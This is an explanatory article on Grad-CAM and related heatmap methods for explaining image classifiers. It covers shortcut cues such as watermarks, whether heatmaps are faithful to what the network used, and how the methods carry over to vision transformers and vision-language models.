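# Grad-CAM as a tool for letting domain experts explain and correct neural network outputs

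## What is a heatmap explanation, and what would an expert do with one?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining the output of a neural network that classifies images. Given an image and a class, such as "horse" or "pneumonia", it produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that raised the network's score for that class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, which are built for images. A physician or a biologist can read the overlay without knowing any machine learning, so researchers have tried to use heatmaps to let domain experts check what a network does and correct it where it goes wrong.

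### The horse and the source tag

A comparison of two image classifiers shows why such a check is useful. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on the class "horse". Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

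The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's were concentrated almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, where some of the photographs carry a source tag naming the copyright holder. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about one fifth of the horse images had such a tag. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the output changed to "horse".

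Accuracy could not have revealed this because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and carried the same tags. A classifier that relied on the tag would therefore get them right.

The faulty classifier was not a neural network, and the heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not Grad-CAM. But neural networks can pick up the same cue. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues found that a convolutional network they had trained on five of the benchmark's classes relied on the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports heatmaps that highlight the watermarks for an anomaly-detection network.

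### From photograph to score

One photograph in this collection has a horse in the middle and a source tag in the bottom-left corner. To a computer, it is a grid of numbers, for example 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. Training means finding good values for the weights.

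In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters that slide across the grid. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and a layer usually produces hundreds of them. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in later layers to larger structures such as parts of objects. Feature maps also get smaller in later layers. In VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the maps of the last convolutional layer measure 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a patch of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. For the photograph above, one of these maps might have high values in the cells around the horse's head, and another in the few cells over the lettering at the bottom left.

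The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, the probability of that class is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_k e^{y^k}}$$

With scores of 6 for "horse", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car", and no other classes, the probability of "horse" is about 95%.

During training, a loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. For classification, the loss is usually $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is near zero when $p_c$ is high and grows as $p_c$ falls. A training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence lies, so a network that gets "horse" from the animal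 can have the same loss on this photograph as one that gets it from the tag.

Those steps use a gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An explanation method can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. If the rate at a pixel is 0.02, raising that pixel's value by one unit while keeping everything else the same raises the horse score by about 0.02. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes gradient-based explanations as measures of sensitivity.

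A saliency map scores the parts of an input by their importance to the output. The simplest kind for images plots the size of the gradient at each pixel. LRP instead divides the network's score among the pixels, so that their shares add up to it. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, where the network has already detected parts of objects but the grid still preserves their positions. It averages the gradients for each map and uses these averages as weights to add the maps together.

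### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

Researchers use the term "shortcut", or sometimes "confounder", for a cue like the source tag that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the decision rule instead of the cue, and defines it as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions such as real-world use.

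*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives a more formal definition. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model relies on such a correlation. A person has to decide which features are relevant, because this cannot be determined from the data alone. The survey's running example is a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a spurious cue if the task is to recognise the bird by its appearance, but if the task is to sort birds by habitat, the water is the relevant cue and the plumage is spurious.

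Spurious correlations can come from data collection or from the world itself. The correlation between horses and the copyright tag came from data collection. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, and the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. A more representative set of horse photographs would weaken that correlation, but more representative bird photographs would do little to weaken the one between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds do spend more time near water.

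Even when the proper features are available, a network often learns the shortcut. The labels specify what is in the picture but not how to recognise it, and a shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy than the features a person would use. For example, tags look much alike from one photograph to the next, while horses differ in colour, pose and distance from the camera.

The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse who became famous among scientists around 1900 because he seemed able to count. Hans was in fact responding to subtle facial expressions of the people who questioned him, and he could not answer when he could not see a face. Marking his answers right or wrong would never have exposed this. Someone had to hide the face, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag. A heatmap can help an expert choose what to hide before running such a test.

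### Faithfulness and overlap with the expert

A heatmap is only a good suggestion if the output depended on the regions it marks. Faithfulness is the degree to which this holds. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, states that an explanation should ideally identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Overlap with the expert is a separate property. It is the degree to which the heatmap covers the region that an expert considers relevant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a similar distinction for language models between faithfulness and plausibility, by which they meant how convincing an explanation is to people.

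Overlap and faithfulness require different measurements. To measure overlap, researchers compare the heatmap with an expert mask, a region drawn by the expert. They may check whether the hottest pixel falls inside the mask, or compute the share of the total heat that does. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses intersection over union, the area that the heatmap and mask share divided by the area they cover together, with lesions on mammograms as its example. Unlike these calculations, measuring faithfulness requires running the network again. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention, such as deleting pixels from the hottest to the coolest. The intervention must be specified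 because filling the gaps with grey may give a different result from filling them with something else, and an image full of holes may resemble nothing in the training data.

The horse photograph shows that a heatmap can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose that a classifier relies only on the tag, and that an expert draws a mask around the horse. One heatmap highlights only the tag. Covering the tag makes the horse score collapse, so this map is faithful, but it has no overlap with the expert's mask. Another heatmap highlights the whole horse and nothing else. It matches the mask perfectly and the expert would probably approve of it, but covering the horse does not change the score, so the map is unfaithful.

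The second map does more harm because it gives the expert no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need one. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels.

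Not everyone follows this rule. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of medical models that process both images and text, measures how much heatmaps overlap with regions marked on chest X-rays. It separately covers patches of the image to see which ones change the output. It counts a heatmap as faithful only if it passes both tests. A heatmap that correctly showed the model using a source tag would fail, because the tag is outside the marked regions. The separate measurements are sound, but the combined verdict mixes what the model used with what it should have used.

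No explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so will differ from it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

### Judging, diagnosing and correcting

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues named three purposes for explanations, depending on how well a system performs compared with people. When the system is much weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they help users place an appropriate amount of trust in it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, people could learn from them how to make better decisions. The paper presents finding bias in a dataset as a way to make networks generalise better, but the three purposes do not include letting an expert correct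 a network through its explanation.

An expert may want to use a heatmap to judge a single prediction, diagnose a model or correct it.

A radiologist judging a single prediction has to use one scan, one output and one heatmap to decide whether to accept the output. For this, the heatmap must look different when the prediction is right than when it is wrong, but it need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanation highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users would make better decisions with this system, although the highlights have no connection to how the classifier works. Conversely, a faithful heatmap can be falsely reassuring, because a network may rely on exactly the right lesion and still mislabel it.

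In diagnosis, an expert uses individual images as evidence about the model. The heatmaps must be faithful, and the choice of images matters too. In an extreme case, a single heatmap with all its heat on a copyright tag may be enough to raise suspicion. But if only a fifth of horse photographs carry the tag, someone who inspects five at random has about a one in three chance of seeing no tag. Teso and colleagues warn that even if each explanation is faithful, the set can give an incomplete and overly optimistic picture if it does not cover the range of the model's behaviour. Diagnosis can tolerate some false alarms, because an expert who suspects a region can ask for a test with that region covered.

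Correcting the network is the most demanding use of a heatmap. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), introduced by Schramowski and colleagues, the network shows its prediction and an explanation, and a person corrects either one. XIL is mainly meant for predictions that are right for the wrong reasons, such as the label "horse" when the heatmap highlights the tag. Ordinary training does little to fix these cases because the label is already correct. In XIL, the expert marks the tag as irrelevant, and training takes that mark into account.

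This works only if the heatmap is faithful to the model. Teso and colleagues point out that if it isn't, the fault the expert sees may be in the explanation rather than the model, and that asking for a correction then deceives the expert and gives the model no useful information.

The expert must also be right about which regions matter. This is easy with a source tag, but harder with the sugar beet leaves that Schramowski and colleagues studied, some of which came from infected plants but showed no visible symptoms. They note that even an expert can't be certain what a valid explanation for such a leaf should look like. An expert who rules out a region of the leaf may therefore rule out a real sign of disease.

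Finally, training must correct the cause of the error, not just the heatmap. One way to feed back the expert's mask is an explanation loss, a term added to the training loss that penalises disagreement between heatmap and mask. Training can reduce this term by making the horse score independent of the tag, but it may also do so by altering only the gradients used to compute the heatmap, which leaves the dependence in place. For this reason, Akter and colleagues caution that a Grad-CAM map which concentrates more on a lesion after such training does not, by itself, establish greater faithfulness. For the horse photograph, a direct check would be to paste the tag onto a car again and see whether the network's output still changes to "horse".

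## How does Grad-CAM compute its heatmap?

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method that works only for one type of convolutional network. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed that a network of this type already contains a heatmap for every class, which can be extracted just by reordering a sum.

### Class activation mapping

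In these networks, global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer and replaces each feature map with its mean. A single linear layer then turns the means into class scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the map, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

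The two forms differ only in the order of the sums. The bracket on the right is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map has one value for each cell of the grid, and the class score is the mean of these values. On a 14 by 14 grid, which has 196 cells, a cell with the value 98 adds 0.5 to the score. Zhou and colleagues do not divide by $Z$, the number of cells, so in their version the score is the sum of the values.

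The reordering works because pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same weight. Many networks don't pool this way. In VGG, several fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer. The first has a separate weight for every cell of every map, and nonlinear functions come after it, so the network has no single weight for how much a feature map counts towards "horse".

To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace its fully connected layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 feature maps, a pooling layer and a new linear layer. They then trained the modified network on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The share of images whose top-ranked class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Someone who already has a trained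 VGG network would therefore get heatmaps for a different, slightly less accurate network.

### From gradients to a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues avoided rebuilding the network by using gradients to compute the weight of each feature map. These gradients exist in any network whose class score is a differentiable function of its feature maps, whatever layers lie in between.

The computation starts with a forward pass. The network processes the photograph, and the software stores the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. The user picks a class, such as "horse". A backward pass from the score for that class to the stored layer then gives the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every map. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all positions to get one weight for each map:

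$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A feature map gets a large positive weight if raising its values would, on average, raise the horse score. The weight is negative if raising them would lower it. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces every negative total with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

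ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a grid the same size as the feature maps. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the photograph as colours. The enlargement uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in each pixel with a weighted average of the four nearest grid cells.

Grad-CAM computes its weights as if the network above the chosen layer were linear, and Selvaraju and colleagues call each weight a "partial linearization" of that part of the network. A gradient measures how a very small change in a feature map would affect the class score, but Grad-CAM multiplies it by the map's full value. If the layers above respond differently to large changes than to small ones, the product is only an estimate of the map's contribution.

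### A worked example

Suppose that the last convolutional layer produces only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to the head of a horse at the top left, and the second to a cart wheel at the bottom right:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of the horse score is 0.5 at every cell of the first map and −0.5 at every cell of the second, because this network treats wheels as evidence for "car" and against "horse". Averaging four equal numbers changes nothing, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted sum is

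$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and ReLU turns it into

$$L^{\text{horse}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap marks the horse's head but leaves out the cart, which is evidence against the class. If the network is linear above this layer and has no constant term, the horse score is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the cart, the same photograph would score 2 and have the same heatmap.

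Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that a user wants to see what supports the class, and that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. They also tested it on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest hot region and counting how often the class or the box was wrong. The error was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This test measures how well the map overlaps the object, and deleting negative evidence can improve that overlap while leaving out something the score depended on. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of negative evidence as a structural limitation of the method.

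Leaving out evidence that lowers a class's score can hide shortcuts. Suppose a network has learned to associate a source tag with horses, and someone gives it a photograph of a car with that tag. The tag may lower the score for "car", but it won't appear in the heatmap for "car". It can appear in the heatmap for "horse", but the expert has to request that heatmap separately.

### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

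Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM, apart from negative cells, when a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. In such a network, each cell of map $k$ enters the class score once, multiplied by $w^c_k / Z$. The gradient at every cell is therefore

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

All $Z$ gradients in a map are equal, so their average is also $w^c_k/Z$, and the weighted sum is

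$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}$$

This is the class activation map (CAM) divided by a constant. The constant is 1 if pooling adds the cells instead of averaging them, as in the formulas of Zhou and colleagues. It doesn't affect the coloured overlay, because software rescales the values before displaying them. CAM as originally defined has no ReLU, so the two maps match only where the values are positive.

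The network in the worked example could be of this kind. Each map has four cells and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so the linear layer's weights must be 2 and −2. The two maps have means of 1 and 0.5, so the score is again 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

In networks with more layers above the feature maps, the gradients usually differ from cell to cell, and their average may not represent any of them well. HiResCAM, a later variant, therefore keeps each cell's own gradient.

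### Choices that change the picture

The equations leave several choices to the user or the software, and a heatmap in a publication or on a clinic's screen rarely shows what those choices were.

The heatmap depends partly on which convolutional layer is used. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers in AlexNet and VGG-16 using a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmap located the cat best at the deepest convolutional layer and got progressively worse at earlier ones. They expected this, since early layers detect only local features. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers usually produced similar heatmaps, but the differences were larger where the network reduced the size of its feature maps.

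The layer also sets the resolution. On VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, each value covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation smooths the overlay without adding detail, so the soft edge of a hot region doesn't show where the evidence ends. A source tag 48 pixels wide and 10 pixels high would cover about three cells and look like a round blob in the corner. When Selvaraju and colleagues started from heatmaps to outline objects, the method missed bicycles, and they suspected that the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes. In their work on CAM, Zhou and colleagues attributed the poor localisation of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, to its 7 by 7 grid, and removed layers to obtain a 14 by 14 one.

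Grad-CAM computes a separate heatmap for each target class, including classes to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, imperceptibly to a person, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the two animals fell below one in a quadrillion, yet Grad-CAM still located each animal when its class was the target. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that a neat heatmap for "pneumonia" doesn't show that the network assigns pneumonia a high probability.

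The target can be a class score or any other number that the network computes from the image, as long as a gradient exists. Selvaraju and colleagues used the score of a possible answer as the target for a network that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

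Even for a single class there are two candidates, the class score and the probability that softmax makes from it. Grad-CAM's definition uses the score, but Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that use the probability, which is often easier to obtain when someone else supplies the network. The two can give different pictures. The gradient of the probability is

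$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over all classes. A feature map that raises the scores of all classes equally gets a weight of zero here, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Using the score produces a map of what supports "horse", and using the probability produces a map of what supports "horse" over the alternatives.

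The last step before display is rescaling. Software usually stretches each heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$\hat{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

After rescaling, weak and strong maps look alike. The heatmap from the worked example has a peak of 2, but one with a peak of 0.02 in the same cell would produce the same overlay. Rescaling can even create a red spot when the cells barely differ. If three cells have the value 1.00 and the fourth has 1.01, the fourth becomes 1 and the others become 0.

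The values that rescaling discards can be informative. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew heatmaps for a network's five highest-ranked classes, some of which were not in the picture. They treated a class as absent if the peak of its heatmap before rescaling fell below a threshold, which a person who sees only the rescaled overlay could not check. Otherwise, the heatmap counted as correct only if its hottest point lay on an object of that class. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for excitation backpropagation, a rival method.

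### Finer detail and opposing evidence

The paper that introduced Grad-CAM also offers two ways to show something that the basic heatmap leaves out.

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by combining the heatmap with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient for every pixel, but as it works backward through the network, it passes on only positive gradients at units that were active. The result resembles a sharp drawing of the picture's edges and textures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this drawing, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged heatmap. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes, but not the dog beside it.

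Selvaraju and colleagues showed such pictures to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each one depicted. The workers chose correctly for 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and 44.44% of those made with guided backpropagation alone. The lower figure fits the paper's observation that guided backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for different classes. The information about the class in Guided Grad-CAM therefore comes almost entirely from the coarse heatmap. When stripes appear in the product, the heatmap shows that the region matters for "tiger cat", but guided backpropagation would have drawn the stripes for "boxer" too, so an expert should be slow to conclude that the network relied on the stripes in particular.

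The other addition recovers the evidence that ReLU removes. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient and otherwise compute the heatmap as before. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because it highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the worked example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, the sum becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

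and only the cart wheel at the bottom right survives the ReLU. An expert can view the two heatmaps side by side, but separate rescaling gives both a peak of 1, although the evidence for "horse" was twice as strong as the evidence against it.

### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

Later methods mostly keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change how the weights come about.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) developed Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM often highlighted only one of several objects of the same class in a picture, or only part of a large object. They trace both faults to the averaging of gradients. They imagine three feature maps of 80 cells each, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. The gradient is 1 at active cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. An object that occupies few cells therefore fades from the heatmap, even though the network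 detected it just as clearly.

Their remedy replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_i\sum_j a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ are meant to compensate for the size of the active area. In the example, setting each coefficient to one divided by the number of active cells in its map would give all three maps a weight of 1. For real networks, the paper derives a formula for the coefficients from second and third derivatives of the score.

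Lerma and Lucas examined that formula and concluded that it changes very little. As implemented, it simplifies to

$$a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \left(\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\right)\dfrac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}}$$

where $S^c$ is the score before softmax. They ran VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that the second term in the denominator was usually small compared with 2, so nearly all coefficients were close to one half. A constant factor disappears in rescaling. What remains is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging, a version that they had also found in software under the plain name "Grad-CAM". A few coefficients were far from one half, including one near −1.4 million, because the denominator can come close to zero.

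This weakens the reason for introducing the coefficients. If they all equal one half, the three maps in the example get weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, in the same proportions as under Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ can still produce a different heatmap because it ignores negative gradients. If the wheel detector in the example also had a value of 2 at the top left, over the horse's head, Grad-CAM would subtract 1 from the heat there, while the positive-gradient version would leave it at 2.

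Score-CAM does not use gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Score-CAM* that a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes and can vanish where a function has levelled off, even if the feature was important in bringing the function to that level. In one example, they took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and used each as a mask that left only its highlighted regions visible. The map with the highest weight raised the class score the least.

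Score-CAM uses this check to compute the weights. It enlarges a feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it, which darkens everything outside the map's active region. The network then processes the darkened image, and Score-CAM records the class score minus the score for a baseline image. After repeating this for every map, it converts the recorded values into weights with a softmax and computes the weighted sum of the maps as before. VGG-16 has 512 maps in its last convolutional layer, so one heatmap takes hundreds of forward passes, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

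Score-CAM computes its weights with a softmax, which produces only positive values, so no feature map can count against a class. It therefore has no equivalent of Grad-CAM's negated-gradient map. Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM also draws heatmaps for classes that the network rejects. Wang and colleagues show a well-placed heatmap for "tiger cat" on a picture to which VGG-16 gave that class a probability of 0.2%.

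To compare the methods, they used each heatmap to hide half of the pixels in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The network's score for the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The test favors Score-CAM because it resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights. Stefani and colleagues describe a related method, Ablation-CAM, which sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative drop in the class score as that map's weight.

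### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 196 tokens. Many models add one more, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from all the others. After the last layer, a standard vision transformer computes its class scores from the class token alone.

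To apply Grad-CAM, researchers usually discard the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of their patches. The first number in each token then serves as one feature map, the second number as another, and so on, and the two equations apply as before. But Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, stress that the grid exists only for display. Attention has mixed the tokens by then, so the token for a patch may hold information from elsewhere in the image. Heat over the horse's back could in principle reflect information from the source tag.

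Using the last layer, the usual choice, also fails because only the class token goes on to the classifier. Changing a patch token at that layer has no effect on the score, so its gradient is zero and the heatmap is nearly blank. One solution is to use an earlier point in the network, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token through attention. Another is to take the weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens.

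Wall and colleagues list six places within each layer where the grids could be taken from, among them the normalised tokens before attention, the attention weights, and the output of the small network that follows. These six options, the choice of layer and the two ways of computing weights together give well over 100 possible heatmaps for a single image and a standard model. Wall and colleagues drew these heatmaps for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and others looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the last one. Wall and colleagues do not claim that any version is the correct one.

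Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to transformers seldom state which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, and found only 26 that justified their adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample covers only a few large venues, but it suggests that a heatmap labelled "Grad-CAM" on a transformer is usually one of many the researchers could have produced. They could have picked the most convincing one without intending to mislead anybody.

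Some transformers avoid the problem because they average their patch tokens and pass the mean to a linear layer. CAM requires this structure, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the original formula works here without changes or extra training. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses a similar formula, called Token-CAM, with models whose image encoder is a transformer. Token-CAM discards the class token, multiplies the final patch tokens by the classifier's weights for a class, and enlarges the resulting grid. If the classifier reads only the class token, the map shows how the classifier would score each final patch token, even though it did not use those tokens to compute the actual score.

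### Vision-language models

Vision-language models process images together with text, so a user can ask for a heatmap for a phrase instead of a fixed class. CLIP, a widely used example, has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which produces a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for matching images and captions closer together. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists $F_I$ and $F_T$:

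$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

Grad-CAM can use this similarity in place of the class score. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) takes the gradient of the similarity between the image and a prompt with respect to the activations of a layer in the image encoder. It averages the gradient over positions to get the weights, then applies a ReLU to the weighted sum of the activations. The paper compares heatmaps for different prompts to study how CLIP connects attributes, such as colours, with the objects they belong to.

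When CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, its last layer has the same problem. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore took the patch tokens from the layer before it. The result still highlighted spots unrelated to the text, and they concluded that such tokens are unsuitable for CAM methods. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, takes its grids from inside the attention mechanism and weights each position separately, based on a softened version of the class token's attention to it.

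Other models, such as BLIP, combine image and text inside the network through cross-attention, in which each word of the text draws information from the image patches. This makes it possible to compute a heatmap for a single word. Cross-attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and each head has a table of how strongly every word draws on every patch. Wall and colleagues describe a version of Grad-CAM that takes one word's row from each table, weights it by the average gradient of the score, and adds the rows together. The heads are thus used in the same way as feature maps in a convolutional network. Later steps in the same layer produce one output per word and none per patch, so their outputs can't be arranged into a grid over the image. When Wall and colleagues applied this method to BLIP's score for whether image and text match, the location of the heat depended heavily on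 the chosen word and layer.

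## Does the heatmap show what the network used?

As evidence for the method, the paper that introduced Grad-CAM measured how well its heatmaps locate objects and how well they agree with the effect of covering parts of the image. Only the second measurement helps show whether the heatmaps are faithful to what the network used. Later studies found cases where Grad-CAM marks regions that lowered the class score or could not have affected it.

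### Locating objects

The ImageNet localisation challenge requires a method to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its peak and drew the box around the largest connected piece. In their main comparison, Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16 got the class or the box wrong for 56.51% of images, and CAM, on the rebuilt network it needs, did so for 57.20%. When each network had five guesses per image, CAM had the lower error rate, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

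Grad-CAM's narrow lead over CAM with one guess comes from its more accurate classifier. The ordinary network used with Grad-CAM misclassified 30.38% of images, while the rebuilt network used with CAM misclassified 33.40%. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM.

These figures measure overlap with objects, not faithfulness. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) reject overlap as a measure of whether an explanation is correct. They accept it as a measure of what the network relies on once the explanation method is known to be faithful. Low overlap then suggests that the network relies on the background.

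### Covering parts of the image

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each photograph in turn and recorded how much the network's score changed. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap, where 1 means both rank the patches in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for excitation backpropagation, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods.

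That claim compares Grad-CAM with other methods, and a correlation of 0.254 is weak. If it is Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, the patches' ranking by heat accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their ranking by effect. The comparison with CAM also partly reflects differences between networks, because CAM needs its own architecture. On that architecture, the two methods give the same map except in negative cells.

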